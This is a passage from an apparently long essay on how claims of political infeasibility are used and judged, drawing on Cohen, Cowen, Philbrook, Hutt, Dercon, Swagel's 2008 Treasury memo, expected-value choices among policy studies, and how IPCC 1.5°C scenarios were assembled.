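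The convention has some merit, because the effects of a change are uncertain and people have at least seen how the present policy turns out. That justifies asking the sponsor of a health bill for evidence that it would improve people's health, but it doesn't justify accepting without evidence that the Senate would vote it down. Anyone who says that the bill can or cannot pass should offer some support for that claim. If neither side has any evidence, both should admit that they don't know.

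Hirst points out that the best evidence that a policy can work is that somebody has done it, so if critics persuade a government not to try a policy by calling it impractical, that evidence never appears. He suggests trying the policy in a limited form. Stockholm's congestion charge began that way, but some policies, such as constitutional amendments, can't be tried in one city first.

### Only the other side's plans are utopian

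The economist Milton Friedman wanted the American government to stop propping up the price of milk. Cowen (2007), in *The Importance of Defining the Feasible Set*, imagines the dairy lobby replying that this is utopian, because the price supports still exist and a world without them therefore looks less realistic than a world with them. Friedman's supporters would say, correctly, that a reform isn't impossible just because nobody has adopted it yet. But then they can't dismiss a socialist's plan on those grounds either.

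Cowen thinks many reformers are inconsistent about utopianism. They have to be a little utopian to rank their own proposal above the status quo, but they reject better and more ambitious proposals as *too* utopian without explaining where the limit is or why their own proposal falls within it.

If the dairy lobby's argument worked, it would defeat every reform. Cowen calls someone who accepts it a "feasibilist". Whenever anybody points out a problem, the feasibilist replies that the people involved would have fixed it already if they could, so it must not be worth fixing. Cowen admits that this view is consistent and therefore hard to refute, but hardly anyone believes it. People tend to adopt it only while arguing against somebody else's plan.

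Hirst describes the same reasoning with the old joke about the economist who ignores a $20 bill in the street because, if it were real, somebody would already have picked it up. He thinks the argument works better against advice to companies than against advice to governments. Companies have a strong interest in taking profitable opportunities, but a regulator's staff may have private incentives that differ from the regulator's official goals, so a good policy can go unadopted for a long time.

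The status quo should be judged for feasibility too. In *The Plausibility Plague* (2013), Ira Stoll complains about a journalist who thought big cuts to Social Security and Medicare were unlikely to pass. Stoll replies that the government can't keep paying current benefits indefinitely without dramatic tax increases, more workers or cheaper medical care. Anyone who calls the cuts unrealistic should therefore say how realistic those alternatives are.

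Someone can honestly apply one test to two plans and get different answers. A senator may give her own modest subsidy a 30% chance and universal insurance a 3% chance, and have good reasons for both. Cowen suggests that people say how feasible they think their own proposals are and how much feasibility should count. The senator does this if she announces both figures. If she gives only the figure for universal insurance, her colleagues should ask for the other one.

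### When the speaker is the obstacle

In his 1991 lectures *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen explained what is wrong with arguing from a premise that you make true yourself. His example is a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that he won't return the child he has taken unless the parents pay him, and that the parents should therefore pay. A friend of the family could offer the same argument as sensible advice. The premises are just as true when the kidnapper states them, but the argument is outrageous coming from him because he makes the second premise true and could return the child for nothing.

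Cohen turned this into a test for political arguments, which is to imagine different people making the same argument for a policy to different listeners. If the argument no longer justifies the policy when it comes from the people who make its premise true, those people still have to justify their behaviour. Cohen had in mind the British government's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of low top rates said that talented people would work harder and that the poor would benefit as a result. Cohen imagined the talented rich saying this to the poor in person. They would have to explain why they would work less at 60%, when they could choose how hard to work.

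A senator can be in the same position as the kidnapper. A reporter who says "The health bill can't pass because the Senate will vote it down" gives useful information. But a senator who says this and will vote no herself leaves out her reason for voting that way, which is what her listeners most want to know.

An argument can fail this test and still be true. It may still be wise for the parents to pay, and a president still has to plan around the senator's refusal. Most refusals are also nothing like kidnapping. The senator may believe that the bill would close hospitals in her state, or she may have promised her voters to oppose it. Those are real reasons that people can argue with. She is being evasive only if she predicts that the bill will fail instead of explaining why she opposes it.

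A legislator who says a policy can't pass may be right about how her colleagues will vote. When Senator Feinstein told a group of children in February 2019 that the Green New Deal couldn't pass, Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. The following month the Senate refused to take up the resolution by 57 votes to none. Most Democrats voted "present" to protest the way the Republican leader had forced the vote. Feinstein's own vote would have made no difference to the result, but the children could still fairly have asked how she would cast it.

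It is harder to tell whether the label is blocking an idea when many people are each a small part of the obstacle. Twelve undecided senators can each truthfully say that a bill would fail even with their vote, but if they all vote no for that reason, together they defeat it. AI companies are in a similar position when they call a slowdown impossible because their rivals would never agree, since each company is one of those rivals to the others.

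### The same complaint from left and right

Current Affairs complains from the left that experts dismiss Medicare for All as impossible. Stoll, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, complains that journalists dismiss cuts to Medicare as impossible. Both argue that people use the label to avoid discussing an idea's merits. Stoll adds that this biases public debate towards the status quo. That seems right, since people can use the same label against both expanding Medicare and cutting it.

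Stoll's own examples are weaker than his argument, because in both of them the writer gave reasons for the label. The New York Times called the economist Glenn Hubbard's ideas for restraining spending on these programmes "politically outlandish", but its reporter also told Hubbard that the programmes were wildly popular and that President George W. Bush's plan to privatise Social Security had failed quickly. A Times reviewer thought a proposal to strengthen civilian foreign policy agencies was "not remotely plausible" because even the Pentagon was facing cuts and more foreign aid would probably take money from teachers and police officers.

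These writers were dismissive, but they gave reasons, which Stoll disputed. He pointed out that President Obama had taken money from planned Medicare spending without much political damage, and that teachers' and police officers' pay comes largely from state and local taxes, not from the federal budget that funds aid workers. So neither writer was blocking the idea, by the definition of a blocking use, though it is easy to feel blocked when someone thinks your idea has no chance, even if they have told you why.

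### "All we lack is political will"

Supporters of a policy can also end a discussion by saying that all we lack is political will. This treats weak or cowardly politicians as the only obstacle, so nobody has to look for others. Often the only evidence that will is lacking is that the policy hasn't passed, and that reasoning is no better than calling a policy impossible because it hasn't passed.

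A policy can fail even when the political will exists, as single-payer insurance did in Vermont. Will also wasn't enough to make HealthCare.gov work when the Obama administration opened it in October 2013 as the website where Americans were supposed to buy insurance under the new health law. The administration had the legal authority, plenty of money and a president whose reputation depended on the site, but six people enrolled on the first day, according to notes that a congressional committee released. Engineers had the site working reasonably well about two months later, so this was a soft constraint, but fixing the software took skilled engineers rather than more determination in the White House.

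Blaming a lack of political will also hides real opposition to a policy. A senator who believes that a health bill would close her state's rural hospitals has plenty of political will, and she is using it to stop the bill. A sponsor who attributes her vote to cowardice is unlikely to think of offering to protect the hospitals.

Current Affairs is more careful than the slogan, since it accepts that a policy has to be economically, logistically and technically workable. But it also says that nearly anything is politically feasible, and that voters should throw out Democrats in Congress if they are too beholden to health care lobbyists. Voters elect only about a third of the Senate every two years. About 15 senators had endorsed Medicare for All in 2022. Unless other sitting senators changed their minds, supporters could win all 33 or 34 seats at the next election and still have no more than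 49 of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Supporters who know this can plan for two or three elections.

Hirschman also included a chapter on the bad habits of progressives, such as assuring people that history was on their side.

Sometimes only the will to act is missing, as with Kim Jong-un and North Korea's exit restrictions. To support this claim, a speaker has to name the person who could act and show that this person has the power to do it. It also helps to say what that person would lose by acting, because that explains the refusal.

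### Judging what the words do

When somebody dismisses a proposal, usually nobody can find out whether they are sincere. In 2018 the oil company Exxon Mobil committed $1 million to promoting a national carbon tax. Greenpeace later tricked one of the company's lobbyists into talking on a hidden camera, and he called its support for the tax "a great talking point" and said the tax would never happen. Hirst thinks the company was probably using the carbon tax to block other climate rules that had a better chance, by drawing support away from them. Most people who discuss policy will never have evidence like that recording.

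Knowing the speaker's motive wouldn't settle much. The lobbyist may have been cynical, but Congress still hasn't passed a carbon tax. A senator who takes money from insurers can give an accurate count of the votes against a health bill without blocking the idea. A lifelong supporter of universal insurance, tired after thirty years of defeats, can block it by telling a young colleague not to bother drafting anything. Bachrach and Baratz go further and suggest that people who dominate a town may not know it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

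Accusations about motive can block discussion too. Someone who tells a senator "You only say that because insurers pay for your campaigns" might be right, but still hasn't checked whether the senator counted the votes correctly.

The label is more likely to be blocking an idea when it gives listeners no way to test the claim or address the obstacle. Listeners who know which votes are missing can check the count or change the bill, but those who know only that an important person thinks the idea is hopeless can only obey or ignore her. Observers can usually judge this from the conversation itself, and they can also look at what happened next, such as whether the staff went on to estimate the bill's cost.

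The test can be unfair to busy people. A committee chair with 40 proposals and time for 10 has to drop 30 without explaining each decision at length, but she can still write a line on each saying why she dropped it and what would make her reconsider it.

Most of the questions below are for someone who calls the health bill politically infeasible. The last is for a supporter of the bill who blames a lack of will.

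| Question | An honest answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop the bill? | "It is eight votes short of 60, and I can't find more than five senators who might move." | "Everybody knows it's dead." |
| If the sponsor got those eight votes, would it pass? | "Probably not. The House would still object to the tax." | "There would be something else." |
| What would raise your estimate? | "If the hospital association backed it, I'd go from 5% to 20%." | "Nothing. I've been here for thirty years." |
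| What chance does your own plan have? | "About 30%, because it needs no new tax." | "My plan is realistic." |
| How will you vote, and why? | "I'll vote no, because I think it would close hospitals in my state." | "It doesn't matter how I vote, because it can't pass." |
| How do you know that the present system can last? | "I'm not sure. It needs more money within ten years, and I'd raise the payroll tax." | "It's up to you to prove that it can't." |
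| Whose will is lacking, and what would acting cost them? | "The committee chair could schedule a vote tomorrow. It might cost her the insurers' support at the next election." | "The politicians just need some courage." |

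## Whether to analyse a policy that looks infeasible, and how to present it

A committee chair may answer all of those questions honestly and still conclude that universal health insurance has only a 5% chance of passing. She then has to decide whether her staff should study it anyway. Her economic adviser has to decide whether to tell her that universal insurance is the best policy, even though he expects Congress to reject it. Her staff can reasonably study something else first because the policy is unlikely to pass, but that is a poor reason for the adviser to keep quiet.

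### Philbrook's case against weighing advice by its chances

Philbrook's *“Realism” in Policy Espousal* (1953) defended economists whose colleagues called them "unrealistic". He agreed that an adviser has to treat some things as fixed, but argued that one who treated everything as fixed, including people's opinions, could only make forecasts. He made six objections to a method in between, in which the adviser gives each possible recommendation one weight for how good the result would be and another for how likely people are to accept it, then recommends whatever scores best overall.

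He began by arguing that there is no common scale for how likely a policy is and how good it is. Suppose, he wrote, that Hitler's government was about to have 100,000 Jews bayoneted to death. A German who weighed advice by its chances might suggest gas as a less brutal method, because a protest against the killing would probably achieve nothing. The example is deliberately horrifying, but the two considerations can be combined by multiplying an outcome's value by its probability. Saving 100,000 lives is worth so much more than changing how people die that even a tiny chance of it could justify the protest. The example does show that an adviser shouldn't help plan a murder, whatever the expected values are, but few disputes about health insurance involve a choice like that.

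Philbrook also doubted that anyone could estimate a policy's chances. An adviser would need to know whom the advice will reach, what those people value and believe, and how each would react. He allowed that someone who advises one minister might know enough, but argued that a professor who teaches an idea can't tell where it will end up. He was right about the professor, but the objection is weaker for a bill in the Senate, where an analyst can at least count likely votes. A rough estimate is often enough to decide whether a study is worth doing.

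His third objection, that a probability of influence may not mean anything, is the weakest. Philbrook thought that ideas have a force of their own, because people are drawn to what they believe is true. An idea can die in one mind or spread from it to thousands, so he doubted that anyone could attach a probability to its success. But diseases also die out or spread to thousands, and epidemiologists routinely attach probabilities to those outcomes. Suppose that each person who accepts an idea passes it on to a random number of others. If the average is 0.9, the idea is certain to die out. If the average is 1.1, an idea that starts with one person has about an 18% chance of spreading without limit (assuming a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts). The probability has a clear meaning, but it is very sensitive to the average, which nobody can measure well, and this supports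 his complaint about estimating the chances.

Philbrook then asked what would happen if every adviser used the method. Nobody could commit to a position until many others had, so they would all wait and the status quo would continue. This is a real danger, and Granovetter's legislators get stuck in much the same way. But Philbrook went too far in calling the resulting guesswork logically impossible, since people can settle on consistent expectations, as Lohmann's ten potential rebels do. The objection also matters only where a policy's chances depend on what other advisers say, which isn't true of the chance that a large insurer will collapse.

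This led him to object on ethical grounds that nobody should follow a rule unless the results would be acceptable if everyone followed it. Whether a rule passes this test depends on how it is worded. Dentistry is a respectable job, even though nobody would grow food if everybody became a dentist. Similarly, it would be bad if all economists backed only what can pass this year, but fine if some drafted bills for this year and others worked out what would be best.

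His last objection is the strongest. An adviser who thinks one policy is best, but recommends another because it is more likely to pass, misleads people about what he believes. If every adviser recommends a small subsidy for this reason, the chair may conclude that experts think it is the best policy available. Some AI researchers have likewise avoided stating which policy they preferred.

Philbrook also pointed out that advisers often don't have to choose between the two kinds of advice. Someone who believes in states' rights can say so and still give good advice on running a federal programme. An adviser has to choose only if recommending one course makes his advice on the other useless. Philbrook conceded that this can happen, because officials listen more readily to criticism from people on their own side. But he wanted anyone who used this excuse to show that it was true in their case.

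He was less convincing about limited time. He said specialisation causes no problem, since an economist can advise the Federal Reserve without studying other banking systems, as long as he doesn't let people think he has compared them. That is a good rule for what an honest specialist should say, but a committee also has to decide which specialists to pay for. The chair can't fund every study, so she has to consider how likely each one is to be useful.

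### Two programmes side by side

In *Politically Impossible*, the economist Hutt (1971) offered a practical remedy. He drew on Philbrook and on Schoeck, who had wanted somebody to write a history of supposed impossibilities that proved possible. He also quoted Milton Friedman's 1953 maxim that an economist advising on policy should say "what should be done in the light of what can be done, politics aside", instead of predicting what is politically feasible and then recommending that.

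Hutt complained that Friedman didn't always follow his own maxim. Friedman's case for floating exchange rates and a negative income tax (cash payments to people on low incomes through the tax system) was basically that the politically conceivable alternatives were worse. Hutt thought economists should prescribe the ideal and recommend the feasible, as long as they kept the two apart. Programme A would be the best politicians could get away with given present opinion, and Programme B would be what the economist would recommend if somebody found a convincing way to explain the issues to voters.

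He showed how this would work with money. An economist might think the ideal system would give every country's currency the same defined value and keep prices stable. Because governments manipulate money to win elections, the economist might instead recommend the gold standard as a simple discipline. If governments wouldn't accept that discipline, he might settle for the International Monetary Fund's existing arrangements, and if inflation made those unworkable, for floating exchange rates. At each step, the economist would say which political assumption had made him give up the previous proposal. A reader who disagreed with an assumption would then know which proposal to go back to.

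In Hutt's 1971 essay, an imagined economist says that floating exchange rates look "politically impossible" mainly because certain officials and bankers are pig-headed. In August of that year, President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, and by March 1973 the major currencies were floating. The obstacle disappeared mostly because the old system broke down, not because anyone had persuaded the bankers.

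Economists may not know enough about politics to write programme A. Hutt gave four answers to this objection. Public debate loses a lot when economists avoid policies that they think politicians will reject. Economists and politicians usually agree about what voters won't currently accept, and someone outside politics sometimes sees more than a politician does. Economists can observe elections just as well as other citizens can, and they already have to consider facts from outside their field, such as technology. Finally, economists have thought carelessly about voting because they kept their assumptions about it hidden.

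Hutt's first answer is a good reason to write programme B, but it doesn't show that economists can write programme A. The second has some support, since politicians do misjudge voters, but that doesn't mean economists judge voters better. His last answer is the most useful, because people who can see an economist's guess about the Senate can correct it.

A reviewer in The Economist objected in July 1971 that no economic policy is "best" apart from politics, because deciding whether inflation or unemployment is worse is a political decision. The reviewer added that the policies Hutt thought economically desirable included abolishing the welfare state and progressive income tax, which many economists would reject. Hutt replied in a letter that the tools of economic theory are as free of values as a corkscrew, and that the need to set priorities is a platitude. He said he had never asked economists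 to ignore politics, only to state their political assumptions and present the ideal policy alongside the politically acceptable one.

His letter corrects the reviewer's summary of his proposal but doesn't fully answer the objection. Programme B depends on the economist's values as well as on assumptions about voters. If the economist doesn't state those values, "the best policy if voters understood the issues" can easily mean "the policy I like". The phrase also suggests that anyone who disagrees has failed to understand. A committee could avoid this by asking for a version of programme B for each of two or three aims, such as covering everyone at the lowest total cost or protecting the worst-off without raising taxes.

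Presenting programme B also risks damaging programme A. Opponents of a modest subsidy could use a memo in which the subsidy's proponents say they would prefer to abolish private insurance. Hutt believed that stating ideal policies openly, even while rejecting them on political grounds, would in time have changed how people voted, but he offered no evidence. An adviser can reduce the risk to the subsidy, though probably not remove it, by explaining why the subsidy is worth having even if universal insurance never passes.

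### When part of an ideal plan is worse than none

Programme B could also do harm if Congress adopted it, or adopted half of it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2013), in *Economics versus Politics*, argue that good economic policy can have bad political effects. Their main example is a trade union that uses its monopoly power to raise its members' wages. Many economists would recommend weakening that power. But higher wages are one of the main reasons people join unions, so the union would lose members, and with them some of its ability to support political parties and counter employers' influence. If employers were already dominant, they might then obtain laws that harmed the country more than the high wages did.

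They set this out in a model with two periods. In the first period a window gives politicians some freedom to choose a policy, $x_1$. That choice affects how much power each group has in the second period, $p_2 = \pi(x_1)$, and the balance of power determines the later policy, $x_2 = \xi(p_2)$. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are society's welfare in the two periods, the best first choice satisfies

$$W_1'(x_1) + W_2'(x_2)\,\xi'(p_2)\,\pi'(x_1) = 0$$

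The first term is the direct effect of taking today's policy slightly further. The rest is the effect of the change in power on later welfare, which ordinary economic advice leaves out. Suppose that weakening the union would bring $10 billion in benefits now, but would raise the chance of a later law that costs $60 billion from 20% to 40%. That increase of 20 percentage points adds an expected loss of 0.2 × $60 billion = $12 billion, so the reform would do more harm than good.

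Acemoglu and Robinson's evidence is historical. Brazil's Workers' Party, for example, grew out of strikes that began at a truck factory and were officially about wages, and it later helped force the military from power. This is good evidence that unions can matter far beyond the workplace. It doesn't show that trimming union wages in an established democracy would do comparable political damage, and Acemoglu and Robinson describe their mechanisms as mainly illustrative. They also say that economists should keep identifying market failures and looking for solutions. Their argument is for studying a policy more broadly, including who would gain power from it.

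Carrying out only part of an ideal plan can do damage even if nobody's power changes. According to the general theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, removing only some of an economy's distortions may make things worse. Dercon (2024), in *The Political Economy of Economic Policy Advice*, illustrates this with a government that subsidises both diesel for private trucks and a state railway. Suppose it costs $100 to move a load by train and $110 by truck, and each gets a $30 subsidy. Customers pay $70 for the train or $80 for the truck, so they correctly choose the train. If the government removes both subsidies, they still choose the train. If it removes only the railway's subsidy, customers pay $100 for the train but still $80 for the truck, so the load goes by road and the country wastes $10.

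The same thing can happen with taxes. If inspectors enforce tax law strictly against every firm except those with friends in the government, those firms can drive honest competitors out of business. Dercon therefore criticises advisers who hand a government an ideal list of reforms, hoping it will adopt some. The government will tend to pick the ones that suit it, and the result may be worse than no reform. He wants advisers to look for the best package that those in power would carry out.

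His example of politically informed advice is Iran's 2010 reform of fuel subsidies. The government put compensation into bank accounts for 80% of the population, but locked the money until parliament approved the reform. Parliament approved it and there were few protests, though compensating households and firms used up about 75% of the first year's savings. This was a clever way to get the reform adopted, but it didn't make higher fuel prices permanently acceptable. Inflation later cancelled out much of the increase, and when the government raised petrol prices again in November 2019, protests spread across the country and the security forces killed hundreds of people.

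The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib in 2020, draws a more sceptical lesson. He says that reformers start with an appealing textbook policy, such as giving money to poor children and severely disabled people, and end up defending an expensive programme for everybody because only that can pass. He thinks people should apply a cost-benefit test to the version that a legislature will really adopt, and should favour leaving things alone if that version fails. For instance, suppose that a campaign for universal insurance has a 10% chance of producing a good law worth $10 billion and a 30% chance of producing a mangled one that does $4 billion of harm. Then

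$$0.1 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.2$$

and the campaign does $200 million of harm on average, even though the bill itself is excellent.

That may be a good reason not to campaign, but nobody can judge whether it is without studying both the good version and the mangled one. It is also a reason to state, alongside Hutt's two programmes, which parts have to go together. A memo to the chair might say: "Programme A adds a public plan alongside private insurance. We recommend it if the Senate stays as it is, because we count 57 likely votes and think three more could be won. Programme B covers everyone through one public plan, paid for by a payroll tax. We recommend it if voters can be persuaded that the tax would replace their premiums. Both recommendations assume that covering everyone matters more than keeping taxes low. If Congress wants B's benefits without its tax, we advise against B."

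### Plans that wait for a window

A policy window is a short period, often after a shock, in which a policy that had no chance can be adopted. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after years of interviews with people working on American health and transport policy. He described three mostly separate streams: problems that have caught officials' attention, proposals that specialists are working on, and political events such as elections and changes in the national mood. A window opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics change, and someone then presents a proposal as a solution to the problem. Some windows are predictable, such as when a law is due to expire, but others follow unexpected events such as a bank failure or a bridge collapse.

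Policy windows usually close quickly, so a proposal that specialists start to develop only after the shock may arrive too late. A drawback of preparing in advance is that officials in a hurry tend to adopt whatever is ready, even if it is bad or was designed for another problem. We can't tell from famous examples how often preparation works, because people forget the plans that were never used.

The rescue of the American banks in 2008 is one of those examples. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, describes it from the inside, as the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy at the time. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, he and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo on what to do if things got much worse. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, they called it "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan", and in April they and Treasury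 Secretary Henry Paulson took it to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve.

The memo set out four options for the government: buy the banks' bad assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into government-backed loans. It described a $500 billion fund, twice the $250 billion that economists were estimating American financial institutions would lose on mortgage securities. The memo went through more than a dozen drafts in March and April, even though all four options needed an act of Congress and Swagel thought there was no prospect of getting one. The economy was still growing, and he believed Congress would act only if Paulson and Bernanke announced that the financial system was on the verge of collapse. By then, he thought, it might be too late.

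In September the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the insurer AIG nearly did, and investors pulled their money out of money market funds. On 18 September, Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for $700 billion to buy bad assets. The House rejected the first bill on 29 September, but Congress passed a revised one on 3 October. A policy that had no prospect of passing in April became law within six months.

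Swagel's judgement in April was conditional, and it was correct. He said what would have to happen before Congress would agree, and then it happened. If the Treasury had heard only "Congress will never approve this" and stopped work, it would have had less analysis to draw on in September.

It is harder to say how much the memo helped. Market participants had been urging the Treasury to buy bad assets for months, so officials would probably have thought of that without it. Having the memo didn't save them from a rushed bill or from losing the first vote. But as the crisis deepened, the Treasury switched from buying assets to buying stakes in banks, which was already on the list, and officials had spent weeks in the spring discussing how it might work. A few people's time over two months is a tiny cost next to $700 billion. (Swagel admits that readers will find his account defensive, and he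 was judging his own work.)

In October 2007, Treasury staff also developed a plan to prevent foreclosures by subsidising interest rates. Congress was reluctant to help borrowers who seemed irresponsible. The Obama administration put a refined version into effect in March 2009, so the work was useful to a different president from the one it was done for.

Swagel's account also shows how a crisis can tempt officials to hide things. He says that Congress would never have approved buying stakes in banks if the Treasury had asked in September, though he insists that Paulson did intend to buy assets and changed course only because conditions got worse. The Treasury explained the change badly, and Congress grew more hostile to the whole rescue. Swagel also notes that politicians find it easier to subsidise banks through insurance than through direct payments, because the cost is harder to see.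 An adviser who puts such a scheme in programme A should tell the public that it can pass because its cost is hard to see. Otherwise he is open to Philbrook's charge of concealment.

His advice to academics is useful for anyone who writes a programme B. He says that whenever they propose to "force" banks to do something, the next sentence should cite the law that allows it. If no such law exists, the plan should include a draft of one, because few people have time to write one well in the middle of a panic.

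### What a study is worth

The chair can make a rough estimate of whether a study of universal insurance is worth the money. Suppose that the study would cost $2 million, that there is a 5% chance that a window for universal insurance opens in the next ten years, and that having the study ready would then be worth $500 million. In millions of dollars, the expected gain is

$$0.05 \times 500 - 2 = 25 - 2 = 23$$

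so the study is easily worth its cost, even though it will most likely never be used. The $500 million isn't the value of universal insurance. It is only the difference the study would make if the window opened, perhaps by preventing a mistake in the payment rules that would take years to fix.

With the other figures unchanged, the study breaks even if the chance of a window is 0.4%, or if readiness is worth $40 million. So the chair doesn't need a precise forecast. Whether she believes 2% or 10%, she should pay for the study. Other doubts can still reverse the answer:

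| What changes | Expected gain before cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25 million | $23 million |
| The chance of a window is 0.3% | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| Others would quickly produce a plan nearly as good, so readiness is worth $30 million | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| There is only a 20% chance that officials would use the study | $5 million | $3 million |
| The study is out of date after two of the ten years | about $5 million | about $3 million |
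| Both of the last two | about $1 million | about −$1 million |

The last two doubts are enough to reverse the answer together, though not separately. Many real studies probably have both problems. The chair can reduce them by asking for a study that staff can update with little work, and by making sure the officials who would have to use it know it exists.

The study could also do harm. Suppose that if the window opened, there would be a one-in-four chance that a ready plan led Congress to pass the benefits without the tax. That would be $1.5 billion worse than what Congress would have done without the plan. Otherwise, the plan would bring the $500 million gain. Its average value would then be 0.75 × $500 million − 0.25 × $1,500 million = 0, and the chair would have wasted her $2 million. A study that warns clearly against splitting the package may lower the risk of that outcome.

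The chair can also wait and order the study when the window opens, if the study takes three months and the window is likely to stay open for a year. She then has only a 5% chance of paying the $2 million, an expected cost of $100,000, and still gets most of the benefit. Waiting doesn't work if the window lasts two weeks, as it nearly did in September 2008. It makes sense to do the slow parts early, such as collecting data and checking what the law allows, and to leave until later the details that would soon be out of date.

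A study can also be useful if no window ever opens. It might show that universal insurance would cost more than its supporters think, which would save them years of campaigning, or it might identify a cheaper policy that could pass now. It might also make a window more likely by giving a sponsor a specific proposal to support. The sum above leaves out these benefits.

### Choosing among many studies

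A positive result isn't enough when money is short, because another study might do more good. Suppose that the chair has $3 million and five proposals:

| Study | Chance of a window | Value of readiness | Cost | Expected gain before cost | Gain per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small subsidy | 60% | $10 million | $1 million | $6 million | $6 |
| Larger subsidy | 40% | $40 million | $2 million | $16 million | $8 |
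| Universal insurance | 5% | $500 million | $2 million | $25 million | $12.50 |
| Emergency plan for the collapse of a large insurer | 2% | $800 million | $1 million | $16 million | $16 |
| Constitutional right to health care | 0.1% | $1,000 million | $2 million | $1 million | $0.50 |

If she chooses the policies most likely to pass, she will pay for the two subsidy studies and expect a gain of $22 million. Ranking the studies by gain per dollar would lead her to pay for the emergency plan and universal insurance instead, with an expected gain of $41 million. The constitutional right would be the most valuable of the five to be ready for, but on these figures it is too unlikely to pass to be worth studying.

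Ranking by gain per dollar can go wrong when one large study would use up the whole budget, so the chair should also compare a few combinations. The same data on hospital costs might serve three studies, which would make the second and third cheaper. The chair also can't always add the gains together, because if Congress passes universal insurance, it will have no use for a study of the larger subsidy.

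The bigger danger is that supporters will make the numbers up. Anyone can justify a $2 million study by claiming a one-in-100,000 chance of a trillion-dollar benefit, because the expected benefit is then $10 million and nobody can show that the chance is really one in ten million. The chair can ask each sponsor what event would make the policy feasible and how often similar events have happened. She can also have the same people estimate the chances for all five policies, so that no sponsor supplies his own figure.

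Even so, this method will undervalue a new idea whose effects nobody can yet estimate, like those Philbrook's professor introduces in a classroom. The chair could set aside a small part of the budget, say $200,000, for short outlines of such ideas, and pay for a full study only if an outline shows a plausible way for the policy to pass or a large enough benefit from being ready.

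## Climate scenarios: which paths were modelled and which were left out

Climate modellers choose which of many possible futures to model, and because they publish their scenarios, anyone can check which options they analysed. By 2018 they had published dozens of scenarios that limited global warming to 1.5°C partly through a technology for removing carbon dioxide that hardly anyone was using, but they had submitted none in which the world economy shrank.

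### How modellers make a scenario

A mitigation scenario describes in numbers how the world could limit its greenhouse gas emissions this century. It might give how much coal each region burns each decade, the area of forest and the price of carbon. Most scenarios come from integrated assessment models, computer programs that link energy, land use, the economy and the climate. The modeller enters assumptions about population, economic growth and technology, then sets a limit, such as the total carbon dioxide the world may emit before 2100. The program usually searches for the cheapest combination of changes that stays within the limit.

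When modellers call a scenario infeasible, they mean only that a particular model has no solution under particular assumptions. Jewell and Cherp, in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, quote modellers who warn that political and social obstacles can make a path that works in a model unattainable in the real world. A model can also exclude a path that is attainable. For example, if a modeller caps the growth of solar power, no scenario from that model will show it growing faster than the cap.

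For its 2018 special report on 1.5°C, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, used scenarios that research teams had submitted to a shared collection. The IPCC doesn't choose which futures modellers explore. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that hosts the collection, each scenario had to come from a paper that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted by 15 May 2018, or from a report that the IPCC considered eligible. The organisers also checked whether the first years of each scenario were plausible. The IPCC acknowledged that its assessment depended on the available studies and on the models' assumptions.

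An option could therefore be missing from the collection because a model had no solution, because the scenario failed a check, or because nobody had studied it. Huppmann, Rogelj and colleagues (2018), in *A new scenario resource for integrated 1.5°C climate change research*, tell users not to treat a missing scenario as impossible unless somebody tried to produce it and failed. They give one example, in which modellers could not meet the strictest climate limit in a world of rival, poorly cooperating countries.

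### From a few scenarios to ninety

Before 2015 most modellers worked on limiting warming to 2°C, the target governments had adopted. The IPCC's 2014 assessment found only a limited number of studies of 1.5°C. Small island states wanted the lower limit, and in December 2015 governments agreed in Paris to pursue efforts to meet it. They also invited the IPCC to report on what limiting warming to 1.5°C would take.

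The IPCC's authors gathered 414 scenarios from modelling teams through an open call. Ninety of them had warming at or below 1.5°C in 2100, and another 132 kept it to about 2°C. Most of this work was recent. Among the sources Huppmann and colleagues list, every project comparing several models dates from 2017 or 2018, and 13 of the 17 single-model studies date from after 2015.

Limiting warming to 1.5°C had not become any easier in those three years. Huppmann and colleagues warn that the number of scenarios of a given type doesn't show how likely that type is. Scientists had few 1.5°C scenarios in 2014 because there was little demand for them, not because the target had to be out of reach. Nor did the ninety scenarios available in 2018 prove that the world could meet it. Only 9 of the 90 kept warming below 1.5°C throughout the century, while in the other 81 the temperature passed 1.5°C and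 came back down.

van Beek, Oomen and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating the political*, studied how the target gained ground and call the process "political calibration". Modellers and policymakers kept adjusting to each other, and each side's work made the other's look more legitimate. Modellers had to weigh what policymakers needed against what they themselves considered realistic, and the wish to widen the range of options against political sensitivities. This is good evidence that politics affects which futures get studied, though it doesn't show that the resulting numbers are wrong. In this case, political pressure also enlarged the option set.

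### Why modellers used carbon removal

Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage means growing plants, which take carbon dioxide from the air, burning them for energy, capturing the carbon dioxide at the power station and burying it. Most of the 1.5°C scenarios used it, but not all. The International Energy Agency estimates that industry captured around 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from plant material in the early 2020s. According to *1.5 °C degrowth scenarios suggest the need for new mitigation pathways* (Keyßer and Lenzen, 2021), the scenarios that the IPCC assessed needed between 100 billion and 1,000 billion tonnes of removal by 2100, mostly by this method and partly by planting forests.

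Modellers relied on bioenergy with carbon capture because it supplies energy while removing carbon, and because it can offset emissions that are hard to eliminate, such as those from aircraft and farming. In 2014 the IPCC reported that many models couldn't meet a limit close to 2°C if modellers restricted bioenergy and carbon capture. The technology is also easy to include, since a model needs little more than a cost, an efficiency and a limit on land to represent it.

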